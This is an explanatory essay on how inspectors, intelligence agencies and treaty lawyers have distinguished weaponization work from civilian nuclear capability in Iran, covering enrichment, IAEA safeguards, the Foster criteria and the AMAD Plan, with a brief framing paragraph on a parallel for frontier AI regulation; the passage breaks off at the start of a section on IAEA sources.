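# Weaponization work and civilian capability in Iran's nuclear program, and whether AI development has an equivalent

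## Background: Iran's nuclear program and the IAEA inquiry

Iran's nuclear program consists of mines, conversion works, enrichment plants and reactors. The Iranian government says all of it is peaceful, but other governments have suspected for decades that it is also meant to produce a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), in 1970 Iran ratified the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1974 it concluded an agreement under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programs, checks its compliance.

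Most of the public argument since 2002 has been about uranium enrichment. A narrower part of the IAEA's inquiry concerned weaponization, the work of turning fissile material into a usable nuclear explosive: design, non-nuclear components, testing, and fitting to a delivery vehicle. The IAEA called its unresolved questions about this work the "possible military dimensions" of the program. Iran has consistently denied working on nuclear weapons.

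### Enrichment

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter variant, or isotope, that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235, which enrichment provides. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235, and anything above 20 percent counts as highly enriched. Weapons typically use about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

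Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. Operators convert the uranium into a gas and feed it into a cylinder that spins very fast. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link hundreds or thousands in chains called cascades, where each machine passes its richer gas to the next.

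Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it further, to weapons grade. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, "precisely the same machines" make reactor fuel and bomb material, and a military plant differs from a civilian one only in how its operators pipe the machines together.

Reactor fuel is also closer to weapons-grade uranium than its enrichment percentage suggests. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that uranium at 5 percent has already undergone about 71 percent of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material. Natural uranium contains roughly 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 5 percent contains only 19, so making reactor fuel already removes most of the unwanted atoms. At 60 percent, the highest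 level Iran is known to have reached, about 97 percent of the work is complete.

An enrichment plant's size doesn't show whether it is meant for bombs or fuel. Fuelling a power reactor takes more enrichment capacity than making a bomb, because a reactor consumes tonnes of fuel every year. Holdren puts Iran's capacity before June 2025 at 60,000 to 100,000 separative work units a year (the standard measure of enrichment effort). Iran's one power reactor, at Bushehr, needs around 150,000, so the plants were too small to fuel it, and Russia supplied its fuel anyway. Holdren infers that Iran wanted a weapon option, a hedge against a Russian cutoff, a start on fuelling future reactors, or most likely some mixture of these. That seems a fair reading, and it leaves the purpose open.

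The level of enrichment is better evidence, but it does not prove that anyone was building a bomb. Naval reactors and some research reactors use highly enriched uranium, and Iran declared that its 20 percent material was fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, which is a reason for suspicion because that material is not suitable for either the Tehran reactor or Bushehr.

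A weapon can also be made with plutonium, but a state has to extract the plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the Congressional Research Service knows of no evidence that Iran has ever had a plant for doing so. The IAEA therefore concentrated on a weapon made with highly enriched uranium.

### What a weapon needs besides fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs several components besides highly enriched uranium. In an implosion device, the type the IAEA considered in Iran's case, conventional explosives squeeze a core of fissile material until a chain reaction can grow in it. Detonators set off the explosives. Because a single detonator produces a wave that spreads outwards from one point, the designer adds a multipoint initiation system, which starts the explosion at many points and reshapes the wave so that it closes evenly on the core. A neutron initiator supplies the neutrons that start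 the chain reaction. A fuzing, arming and firing system keeps the device safe until it reaches its target and then sets it off. The delivery vehicle, in Iran's case a missile, has to keep all these parts working through launch and re-entry. Before any launch, designers test the design with computer models and with hydrodynamic experiments, which are explosive tests of how materials behave under compression, using substitutes for the fissile material.

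None of these tasks requires a centrifuge, and a team can do much of the work without any uranium, so it is plausible to look for weaponization separately. According to the Congressional Research Service, when the 2015 nuclear deal took shape, American intelligence agencies gave separate figures for producing the fissile material and for the remaining steps, and assumed that Iran could do both at once.

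### What inspectors check

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and sampling by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under a comprehensive agreement such as Iran's, the government declares its whole inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities. Inspectors check the declaration by measuring material, applying seals, installing cameras, and swiping surfaces so that a laboratory can look for traces of anything undeclared. The IAEA wants to confirm that no declared material has gone missing. It also wants to confirm that the state has no undeclared material or activities, which is much harder.

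In August 2011, inspectors measured uranium metal and waste at an Iranian research laboratory and found 19.8 kilograms less than the 270.7 kilograms the operator had declared, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) records. The agency reviewed the figures in 2014 and judged that the discrepancy was within the normal uncertainty of such measurements, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

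The Additional Protocol is a legal agreement that widens what inspectors may ask for and where they may go. It grew out of a program the IAEA began at the end of 1993 to get better at finding undeclared work. According to the IAEA's history, existing agreements already allowed some of the new measures, including satellite imagery and environmental sampling, while others needed new legal authority. The agency adopted a model text in May 1997.

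A state that accepts the Protocol reports on its entire fuel cycle (the chain of industrial steps from uranium mine to nuclear waste) and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* also lists fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice, according to the IAEA's *The Additional Protocol*, and take samples at places the state never declared. The Arms Control Association describes this as a change from counting known quantities to assembling a picture of the whole program.

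Iran signed the Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006. It resumed applying the Protocol under the 2015 deal and stopped in February 2021. The IAEA explained in 2011 that without the Protocol, inspectors could still verify that declared material was where it should be, but they could give no credible assurance that Iran had nothing undeclared.

Even the Additional Protocol gives inspectors little help in detecting weaponization work. The measures it adds follow the nuclear fuel cycle, which doesn't include workshops that make detonators or missile parts. Inspectors could account for all of a country's uranium and learn nothing about such a workshop. The IAEA had to rely on documents, procurement records, interviews and satellite images, and member states supplied much of this material. How far to trust it became one of the main disputes.

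### The inquiry, 2002 to 2026

- August 2002: An Iranian exile group told a press conference that Iran had built nuclear facilities without informing the IAEA. Some of its information proved accurate. Reports from this period pointed to a large underground site at Natanz, which turned out to house enrichment, and to a heavy-water plant at Arak. Over the next two years the IAEA confirmed that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in experiments as far back as the late 1970s and early 1980s.

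- 2005: The IAEA learned of the alleged studies documentation, more than a thousand pages that a member state supplied. The papers described a project to produce a uranium compound, tests of high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's re-entry vehicle to take a new payload. With them the inquiry moved beyond unreported uranium to the bomb itself. The IAEA later attributed this work to the AMAD Plan, a coordinated program that by its account Iran ran until late 2003. In September 2005 the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement, and the following February it reported the matter to the UN Security Council.

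- August 2007: Iran and the IAEA agreed on a work plan for the open questions. By February 2008 they had disposed of six of them, and the alleged studies remained. Iran replied that May with a 117-page assessment that dismissed the allegations as resting on forged documents and fabricated data, though it confirmed some of the names of people, places and organizations in them.

- November 2011: The IAEA published the 2011 Annex, an attachment to its regular report on Iran, which set out indicators of weapons-related work in 12 areas. The agency judged the underlying information to be credible overall.

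- November 2013: After ten rounds of talks had produced no agreed method for settling the questions, the two sides signed a Framework for Cooperation. It came to contain 18 practical measures. Fifteen of these dealt with Iran's declared nuclear program and only three with possible military dimensions.

- July to December 2015: Iran and six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited enrichment and widened inspection in return for relief from sanctions. In the same month Iran and the IAEA signed a Road-map for resolving the questions of the 2011 Annex by the end of the year. The agency delivered its Final Assessment on 2 December. It found a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and some activities afterwards, none of which had gone beyond studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The Board closed its consideration of the matter on 15 December.

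- May 2018: President Trump announced that the United States would leave the JCPOA and reimpose sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits until the middle of 2019, then began to exceed them.

- June 2025: On 12 June the Board again found Iran in noncompliance, this time over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began striking nuclear facilities the next day and continued until 24 June; the United States struck three of them on 22 June. These dates come from the Persian text of an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month.

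- February 2026 onwards: The United States and Israel opened a second and longer war on 28 February. President Trump named preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon among its aims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). Strikes were continuing in mid-November, JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported. The IAEA had been unable to inspect the facilities attacked in June 2025, and once the second war began it stopped almost all its other safeguards work in Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service.

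### The question

Enrichment is a general capability, meaning a technology with wide legitimate use that also brings a weapon closer. The Nonproliferation Treaty does not forbid it to a state that accepts safeguards, but Security Council resolutions between 2006 and 2010 ordered Iran to suspend it. If enrichment can be lawful and its purpose ambiguous, can inspectors recognize weapons work by looking for steps that a power program has no reason to take?

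In 2011, the IAEA reported that some of the activities it had identified were dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, and that others were specific to nuclear weapons. The two are hard to tell apart because a weapons-specific activity is defined as one with no credible purpose, or very few, other than making a weapon, and "very few" leaves room for argument. Ordinary armies also use explosives and missiles. Iran told the IAEA that settling some of the questions would require giving inspectors sensitive information about its conventional forces and missiles. This may have been an excuse, but a state with real missile secrets and no bomb project would say the same thing.

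The months around the 2025 war showed how much depends on whether weapons work can be separated from civilian capability. An observer who looked at Iran's uranium would have described the program quite differently from one who looked at its weapons work. Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, by the IAEA's estimate. Yet a public American intelligence assessment that year stated that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, later said that in June 2025 the agency had no information pointing to a structured program to build one, according to the Congressional Research Service.

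People ask the same question about artificial intelligence because frontier models, general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, also have many legitimate uses and may make serious harm easier to cause. If causing that harm required a further, recognizable step, a regulator could watch for that step and leave most AI development alone.

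## What counts as weaponization

All sides in the dispute over Iran agree that assembling a warhead is weapons work and that running a power reactor is not. They disagree about the activities in between. Intelligence agencies, treaty lawyers and inspectors have drawn the boundary in different places, partly because they needed it for different purposes.

### The American estimate of 2007

The best-known definition is in a footnote to the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), a National Intelligence Estimate, which is the most authoritative kind of joint judgment by American intelligence agencies. In its first sentence, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. The footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and weaponization work, together with covert uranium conversion and enrichment, and excluded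 Iran's declared civil conversion and enrichment work.

The headline depended heavily on that choice. In the same document, the agencies reported that Iran had resumed declared enrichment in January 2006 and made significant progress installing centrifuges at Natanz during 2007. If they had counted declared enrichment, they would have had to describe a program that stopped and then restarted.

The halt also made little difference to the agencies' forecast. In 2005 they thought Iran was unlikely to make a weapon before the early to middle 2010s. In 2007 they thought it would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. Treverton (2013), in *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a study for the CIA, explains that Iran's speed depended on how fast it accumulated fissile material, while designing the weapon was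 a well-understood engineering task. Clawson (2007), in *How Much Does Weaponization Matter?*, argued the day after the estimate's release that Iran had only changed the order of its steps and not slowed its progress "by a single day". That is right only if Iran could restart the weapons work and finish it before the uranium was ready.

The agencies' main conclusion seems to have rested on a real discovery about weapons work as well as on the definition. According to Treverton, a June 2007 draft still contained the old judgment that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. New intelligence then led the agencies to recheck their earlier work, and they worried in particular that Iran had planted the new information. Senior intelligence officials kept repeating the main conclusion until at least early 2012.

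The label "nuclear weapons program" was a problem because most readers take it to mean whatever is bringing a country closer to a bomb. That would include enrichment, over which the Security Council had imposed sanctions. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, complained that the agencies had buried an extremely narrow definition in a footnote. Stephen Hadley, President Bush's national security adviser, later suggested that such judgments should come with a pie chart, with each slice sized by the importance of the question. The question of whether Iran was weaponizing would have had a smaller slice than the question of whether it was enriching uranium.

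The definition also, oddly, includes covert enrichment but excludes declared enrichment, although the centrifuges may be identical. The agencies included covert enrichment because they thought Iran would probably use covert plants to make uranium for a weapon. But this makes the definition depend on secrecy rather than technology, so a government can remove a plant from it by declaring the plant.

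In a 2005 report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the State Department had used a much wider definition, describing an Iranian "weapons program" that combined elements of the declared nuclear activities with undeclared work. Two parts of the same government could therefore agree on all the facts about the declared centrifuges and still disagree about whether those centrifuges belonged to a weapons program.

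### "Manufacture" in the Nonproliferation Treaty

Article II of the Nonproliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in manufacturing them. The treaty does not define "manufacture". The word might cover only building a bomb, or it might include work as early as the first design study. Jonas's *Ambiguity Defines the NPT* (2014) is a law review article about the word's meaning.

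The usual starting point is a statement that William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1968. Foster said that the United States did not think a comprehensive definition was possible, and offered some general observations instead. These became known as the Foster criteria, and they contain two tests:

- Purpose: facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive device would tend to show a violation.

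- Components: building a prototype device would count as manufacture, and so would producing components that could only be relevant to a nuclear explosive.

An inspector can apply the component test by examining a part, without knowing why it was made. The purpose test is broader because it can cover activities with many innocent uses, but applying it requires establishing what the activity was for.

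Foster then listed activities that the United States would not regard as violations in themselves, including enriching uranium and stockpiling fissionable material, under safeguards, in connection with a peaceful program. He also allowed research on the properties of plutonium metal as part of developing power reactors. The physicist James Acton pointed out in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008) that people who quote the criteria usually leave this paragraph out. He read Foster as allowing almost anything short of building a bomb, if it was safeguarded and the intent was peaceful. Acton thought intent was impossible to determine in practice, and he admitted that one paragraph of Senate testimony hardly settles the law.

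In 2005, the State Department relied on Foster's purpose test to conclude that Iran was violating Article II. It cited the secrecy of Iran's nuclear work, its hidden procurement channels and the lack of a reasonable economic justification, and said that all the facts had to be considered together. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* records a similar American position, that the treaty requires states to refrain from activities designed to develop a weapons "capability", a much broader term than "manufacture".

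The law professor Daniel Joyner takes the opposite view in *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Legal Mandate of the IAEA* (2011). He argues that "manufacture" has its dictionary meaning of physically constructing a device or, at the broadest, its component parts. He cites the drafting history. A Soviet draft of 1965 would also have forbidden countries to "prepare for the manufacture" of nuclear weapons. An American draft of 1966 mentioned preparations only in its ban on outside assistance, and the final treaty forbids only "manufacture". Joyner reasons that design and research are lawful if the negotiators considered banning preparation and then did not. He adds that Japan and Germany have all the knowledge described in the IAEA's 2011 report, and nobody accuses them of a breach.

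Joyner also rejects the purpose test. Domestic courts infer intent from an act already committed, whereas this test requires guessing what a state intends to do. Evidence that falls short of construction will nearly always fit equally well with a state wanting the ability to build a weapon but not having decided to build one. Joyner calls this strategy "nuclear hedging", a term he takes from the analyst Ariel Levite.

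The drafting history does make it hard to read "manufacture" as covering every calculation about a bomb. The comparison with Japan and Germany is less persuasive. It shows that knowledge alone is not a breach, but a country that acquired the knowledge through its industries differs from one that organized a team to design a warhead. Joyner also concludes that the IAEA had no evidence of Iran constructing any component of a nuclear device. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's summary, which listed work on a weapon design "including the testing of components". Someone has to make components before they can be tested, although these may have had other uses.

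Foster's component test and Joyner's broadest definition would both forbid producing parts that are useful only in a nuclear explosive. They differ on design, research and dual-use work, which is where most of the evidence about Iran lies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty has no mechanism for finding a violation, and the Security Council has never declared Iran in breach of it.

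### What the IAEA may investigate

The IAEA may lack the authority to investigate warhead design even if such work breaks the treaty. Iran's safeguards agreement covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", and its exclusive purpose is to verify that none of this material goes to weapons. Joyner infers that the agency has no authority over work without such material, even work on a bomb. He thinks the 2011 report is full of "concern" and requests for "clarification" because the agency had no rule about such work to apply, and so could not find that Iran had broken one.

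The IAEA reads its duties more broadly. It holds that the standard agreement authorizes and requires it to check declared material ("correctness") and to check that the state has no undeclared nuclear activities ("completeness"). In a footnote to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), the report that included the 2011 Annex, the agency noted that its Board of Governors had confirmed this reading many times since 1992.

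This fits how the agency has worked since the early 1990s, when, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), it began to rely less on routine accounting for declared material. Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013) objects that the Board's decisions are not a legal authority on what the agreement means. But Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, and Albright dismissed the "legal-sounding arguments" of Iran and a few academics as misinterpretations in *Understanding the IAEA's Mandate in Iran* (2012).

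However, completeness concerns undeclared nuclear activities, and a workshop that tests detonators may never handle nuclear material. To investigate such a workshop, the IAEA has to argue that weapons work is a reason to suspect undeclared material elsewhere. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, acknowledged this limit in 2005, when he said that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". In February 2006 he reported to the Board that the agency had limited legal authority to pursue such work without some "nexus to nuclear material".

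In practice the IAEA can ask to visit a place without showing that it has a link to nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service notes that member states disagree about the agency's rights where nuclear material may not be present. If Iran refused entry, the director general could call for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine inspections and may need the Board's approval. The Board would be more likely to approve it if the place had a close link to nuclear material.

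For Iran, the Security Council largely filled the gap. It reaffirmed in resolution 1929 of 2010 that Iran must cooperate on the possible military dimensions of its nuclear program and give the IAEA access to the sites, equipment, people and documents it requested. The agency cited this resolution in 2011 as part of the basis for its inquiry. Joyner accepts that the Security Council can act against a threat to peace, though he regards its choice of Iran as political. These demands lapsed in January 2016, and they returned in September 2025 over the objections of Iran, China and Russia.

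The critics therefore have a reasonable case under the safeguards agreement alone, but a much weaker one about Iran after 2010. The limit ElBaradei described would still matter in a country that no such resolution covers.

### Four classes of activity

In a single sentence, paragraph 44 of the IAEA's 2011 report distinguishes dual-use activities from those "specific to nuclear weapons." The distinction does not allow for degrees, but much of the argument about Iran has been about degrees, so a scale of four classes is more useful.

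| Class | What belongs in it | Example | What the activity shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other use | Work with no credible purpose except a nuclear explosive | Designing a nuclear warhead | Weapons work, though perhaps only on paper |
| Few other uses | Work with a small number of civilian or conventional military purposes | Developing a multipoint initiation system | Probably weapons work, unless the state can show another purpose |
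| Many other uses | Particular items or tasks that are common in industry or ordinary armed forces | Buying dual-use equipment | Little alone, more in combination with other evidence |
| General capability | A whole technology with wide legitimate use that also brings a weapon closer | Enriching uranium | The state could build a weapon sooner, whether or not it means to |

"Weapons-specific activity" covers work with few or no uses outside weapons. What counts as few is a matter of judgment and can change as industries change.

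Classifying each activity separately can miss the weapon that the activities could produce together. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) quotes a February 2024 television interview in which Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared a nuclear weapon to a car, which needs a chassis, an engine, a steering wheel and a gearbox. Salehi said that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, "but each one serves its own purpose". Someone who examined the parts one at a time might accept that defence for every one of them.

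In 2007, American intelligence agencies assessed with high confidence that Iran had been doing research with commercial and conventional military applications since 2003, and that some of it would also be of limited use for nuclear weapons. They did not count this research as a continuation of the weapons program.

### Four tests

An activity's class indicates how suspicious it is. Its usefulness to an inspector also depends on other factors, and four tests cover most of them.

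- Exclusivity: whether the activity has a credible purpose other than a weapon. This extends Foster's component test from objects to work of any kind, and the four classes are grades of it. The more exclusive the activity, the more its discovery proves.

- Necessity: whether a state has to carry out the activity to get a weapon. If the state can skip the step or buy the result, its absence is poor reassurance. Even enrichment is not strictly necessary. In 2007 the American agencies could not rule out that Iran had acquired enough fissile material from abroad, or would do so later.

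- Observability: whether outsiders can detect the activity and recognize it for what it is. A computer study of a warhead may have no other use and still leave nothing for an inspector to find. The American agencies did not report until 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003.

- Organizational separateness: whether the people who do the work are apart from the civilian program, with their own managers and purchasing. If they are, investigators can trace them, and a government can close the work down without closing its reactors. A military connection is weaker evidence, since a defence workshop may be making ordinary arms.

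An activity often meets some of these tests and fails others. Warhead design is exclusive to weapons programs and necessary for a state that wants to build its own weapon, but it is hard to observe. Enrichment at a declared plant is easy to observe but far from exclusive to weapons programs.

### Uranium metal

Turning uranium into metal is a key step in producing a nuclear weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is hard to say whether this step counts as weaponization, because the metal can have other uses.

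Some reactors have run on metal fuel. Iran used imported uranium metal in laser enrichment experiments, which it failed to declare, and in 2021 it said it was making metal for a new type of fuel for the Tehran research reactor. Foster's statement also slightly supports Iran's case. If research on plutonium metal was acceptable under safeguards, it is hard to see why all research on uranium metal would be a violation.

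Metal production therefore fails the strictest version of the exclusivity test, but Iran had little established civilian need for it. In 2011 the IAEA watched Iran install equipment to convert its 20 percent enriched uranium into an oxide, and inspected test fuel plates for the Tehran reactor that also contained oxide. For Iran, making metal belongs among the activities with few uses besides weapons.

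Shaping enriched uranium metal into weapon parts belongs under "no other use", and Iran had instructions for it. Iran acknowledged receiving a 15-page document that described how to convert uranium compounds into metal and how to make enriched uranium metal components. It said it had not asked for the document, which came with information about centrifuges from a clandestine supply network. Pakistan confirmed that an identical document existed there. Possessing the instructions does not show that anyone followed them.

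Metal production scores high on necessity for the kind of weapon that concerned the IAEA. It is also fairly easy to observe, because it uses nuclear material that a state must declare, but inspectors and the state can still disagree about the records. In 2022 inspectors found a discrepancy in material, including metal, that had come from an Iranian research laboratory. Iran supplied corrected accounts in February 2024 and withdrew them that October. Laura Holgate, an American ambassador, told the Board that it remained unclear whether some uranium metal was missing and what it had been for.

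The case is weakest on organizational separation. A declared laboratory held the metal, and the document arrived with centrifuge information, so neither is evidence of a separate weapons team.

The 2015 nuclear deal barred Iran for 15 years from producing or acquiring uranium metal, or doing research on casting, forming or machining it, regardless of purpose. Iran later broke this commitment by producing both natural and enriched metal, although the IAEA's reports indicate that it has since stopped.

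### Enrichment to 60 percent

Enrichment is the standard example of a general capability, but the civilian explanation becomes weak at 60 percent. Uranium at that level suited neither Bushehr nor the Tehran research reactor. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi said that no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching to such high levels. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that a country enriching to 60 percent is "in essence a threshold nuclear weapon state".

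The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to 5 percent or 60 percent, but a 60 percent stockpile is more specific to weapons. A country with Iran's reactors has few plausible uses for it, other than as a step towards a weapon or as a bargaining chip that works because the material could be made into one.

A state can make a bomb without first stockpiling uranium enriched to 60 percent. It could store uranium at a lower level and enrich it the rest of the way once it had decided to build one, though that would take longer. Iran would still have had this option if it had never enriched above 20 percent.

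While inspectors had access, they could observe Iran's high-level enrichment well, because Iran did it at declared plants where the IAEA measured the output. When inspectors found particles at Fordow enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, they raised the matter with Iran, installed extra monitoring and later considered their questions resolved. High-level enrichment was not organizationally separate from other enrichment, because the same sites also produced uranium at much lower levels.

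Enriching uranium to 60 percent is therefore a general capability rather than weaponization, though that level has few civilian uses. It probably brought Iran closer to a weapon than any of the metal Iran is known to have made, because producing fissile material was the slow part of the work. It is not automatically acceptable under Foster's list, since he accepted enrichment and stockpiling only in connection with a peaceful program, and whether Iran had one was in dispute. Under the 2007 definition, Iran could enrich to 60 percent at a declared plant for years without restarting its "nuclear weapons program".

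## Coordination as evidence: the AMAD Plan and the documents that describe it

An ordinary army or university might also do much of the work that the IAEA listed in 2011. Fast cameras and neutron detectors have many buyers, and any country with missiles studies how a payload survives the flight. Each project proved little alone, so the IAEA also looked at who ran them. The first of the 12 areas it listed is the program's management structure.

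Coordination makes coincidence a less plausible explanation. Suppose three laboratories are working on detonators, uranium compounds and a missile payload. If they have different managers and customers, each laboratory's work may have its own ordinary explanation. If one office set all three tasks and expects the results to fit together, a single explanation has to cover them all, and it is hard to think of a product other than a nuclear weapon that needs all three. Salehi's defence of the gearbox and the engine fails for the same reason if one customer ordered both for the same car.

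Defence ministries routinely put unrelated research under one directorate, so a shared manager may show only that someone was in charge. It is stronger evidence of coordination when one team's results match another team's instructions. The IAEA reported such a match in 2011. An explosive system described by a member state had dimensions consistent with those of the payload that, according to the alleged studies documentation, missile engineers had to fit into the Shahab 3.

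Inspectors learn about an organization mainly from papers and people, so the case that Iran's weaponization work was coordinated depends on documents, many of which other governments supplied in confidence.

### From the Physics Research Centre to SPND

The IAEA traced the program to the late 1980s, when Iran began covertly buying nuclear equipment. According to member states, Iran then organized undeclared nuclear work through the Physics Research Centre, at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. A scientific committee oversaw the centre from an institute that coordinated research for the Ministry of Defence.

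Iran confirmed that it had set up the centre in 1989. It said that the staff prepared for nuclear attacks and accidents and gave the ministry scientific advice, and that this work stopped in 1998. A defence ministry could well want physicists for that, but what happened to the site is harder to explain. Iran cleared it completely in late 2003 and early 2004, and said it did so to return the land to the municipality. According to *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a report by Albright, Heinonen and Stricker from Albright's Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, Iran razed about half a dozen buildings and scraped the ground before it let inspectors in. Iran also refused to let them sample the building material it had hauled away, which returning the land doesn't explain.

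According to the IAEA, Iran had gathered the centre's activities into the AMAD Plan by the late 1990s or early 2000s. Its executive officer, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, worked through an "Orchid Office", possibly named after a street in Tehran where the plan had premises. Heinonen (2011) explains in *Building on the Opportunity of the IAEA Report on Iran* that the plan brought together the green salt project, work on high explosives, and the re-engineering of the Shahab 3's re-entry vehicle. Project 5 was to supply uranium, Project 110 covered the warhead, and Project 111 was to fit the warhead to the missile. Most of the activity took place in 2002 and 2003.

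Member states told the IAEA that senior Iranian officials issued a "halt order" in late 2003, which stopped the work rather abruptly. The officials were worried about security in and around Iraq, which the United States had invaded that spring. Staff stayed on to record what each project had achieved, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces so that little would reveal what the work had been. The careful records suggest that someone expected to need the results again, although engineers also write up projects that their employers have cancelled for good.

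Member states also told the IAEA that Fakhrizadeh kept the main organizing role. He first ran the Section for Advanced Development Applications and Technologies (SADAT), which reported to the Ministry of Defence. SADAT had at least seven centres, whose open work had conventional military uses, and it drew on the laboratories and students of Iranian universities. In mid-2008 he became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran and merged the centres into it. In February 2011 he moved to an adjacent site, where he led the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Farsi initials as SPND.

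The evidence is thinner for these successors than for the AMAD Plan. The IAEA thought it understood events up to the end of 2003 well, but admitted it knew less about what followed. Having the same leader makes it likely that many of the same specialists stayed together, but doesn't show that they were still making the same thing, since a government has other reasons to keep explosives experts and physicists employed. In 2015 the agency concluded that the activities after 2003 had not been part of a coordinated effort.

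In August 2015, Iran denied that it had ever run a coordinated program to develop a nuclear explosive, and specifically denied that the AMAD Plan and the Orchid Office had existed as parts of one. But the IAEA reported that in the same round of talks, Iran confirmed "a significant proportion" of the agency's information about the organizational structures. After that, the main disagreement was over what the organizations had been for.

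### Procurement through front companies

The AMAD Plan made some purchases through companies that appeared to be private, according to the IAEA. Several member states named one of them, Kimia Maadan, as a cover for the plan's chemical engineering. The company also helped with purchases for the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the civilian nuclear authority.

A front company shows that a buyer wanted to hide, but not why. Iran said sanctions made it hard for the civilian authority to buy what it needed. In its Final Assessment, the IAEA described purchases through unconnected companies as serving primarily the nuclear fuel cycle. Both an enrichment program under sanctions and a bomb program would need to disguise the final user, so the disguise is poor evidence of weaponization.

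The goods are better evidence. People associated with the AMAD Plan bought or tried to buy high-speed cameras and switches, neutron sources, and radiation instruments. They also sought training courses on subjects relevant to nuclear explosives. The IAEA acknowledged that all of these also had civilian uses, but it was suspicious because of the combination and because of who was seeking them.

In September 2015 Iran confirmed that it had once inquired about a particular high-speed camera, but said that it wanted the camera for a conventional purpose and never bought it. Iran again denied that a named company had tried to acquire high-speed switches. The agency had received no new information on procurement since the 2011 Annex, and had no information about any weapons-related purchasing attempt after 2007. The procurement evidence is therefore a list of suspicious purchases and attempted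 purchases, and its meaning depends on whether the AMAD Plan was what the documents describe.

### Green salt and the link to the missile

Green salt is a uranium compound made when processing ore into enriched uranium or uranium metal, so a country that enriches uranium has an ordinary use for it. A second green salt project outside the declared program is more suspicious, but it could still be part of an undeclared fuel cycle not intended to produce a weapon.

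The green salt project was important because of how the IAEA said its product would be used. Green salt was Project 5.13, part of the larger Project 5, which was to provide uranium for a secret enrichment program. The enriched uranium would then become metal for the warhead that Project 111 was studying how to fit to the Shahab 3 missile. If that account is right, a chemical process with many uses and a missile study with possible conventional uses were two stages in making a single weapon.

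In May 2008 the agency could not demonstrate to Iran that the connection existed. It later saw documents that, in its judgment, established it. ElBaradei had said that the agency's authority was limited without a "nexus to nuclear material", and the documents supplied one, at least on paper, by tying the missile work to uranium.

In 2015 the IAEA judged that the chemical process design was "technically flawed" and of low quality compared with what Iran already had in its declared program. It also found that the Gchine mine, a possible source of undeclared uranium, could not have produced a substantial amount before 2006. The agency found no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond the activities Iran had declared after the fact.

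The flaws in the design are weak evidence about whether the documents are genuine. They may point to a forger who knew less chemistry than Iran did, since it is unclear why Iran would commission a bad version of something it already had. But a secret team that couldn't consult the civilian experts might well produce bad work too. The flaws are fairly good evidence that the project, if real, hadn't got far.

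Albright's Institute for Science and International Security later argued that Gchine had been part of the weapons program from the start. *Gchine Coverup Part 3* says that the Ministry of Defence secretly built the mine and mill from about 1999 to 2003 as the AMAD Plan's uranium source, and hired Kimia Maadan for the early design and construction. The institute relies partly on a Farsi document described in *Gchine Coverup Part 2*. It reads the document as showing that Iran falsified the dates of Kimia Maadan's dissolution to support its statement to the IAEA that the company had no connection with a weapons program.

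### What the IAEA relied on

The IAEA drew on several kinds of information in 2011, and they don't all carry the same weight.

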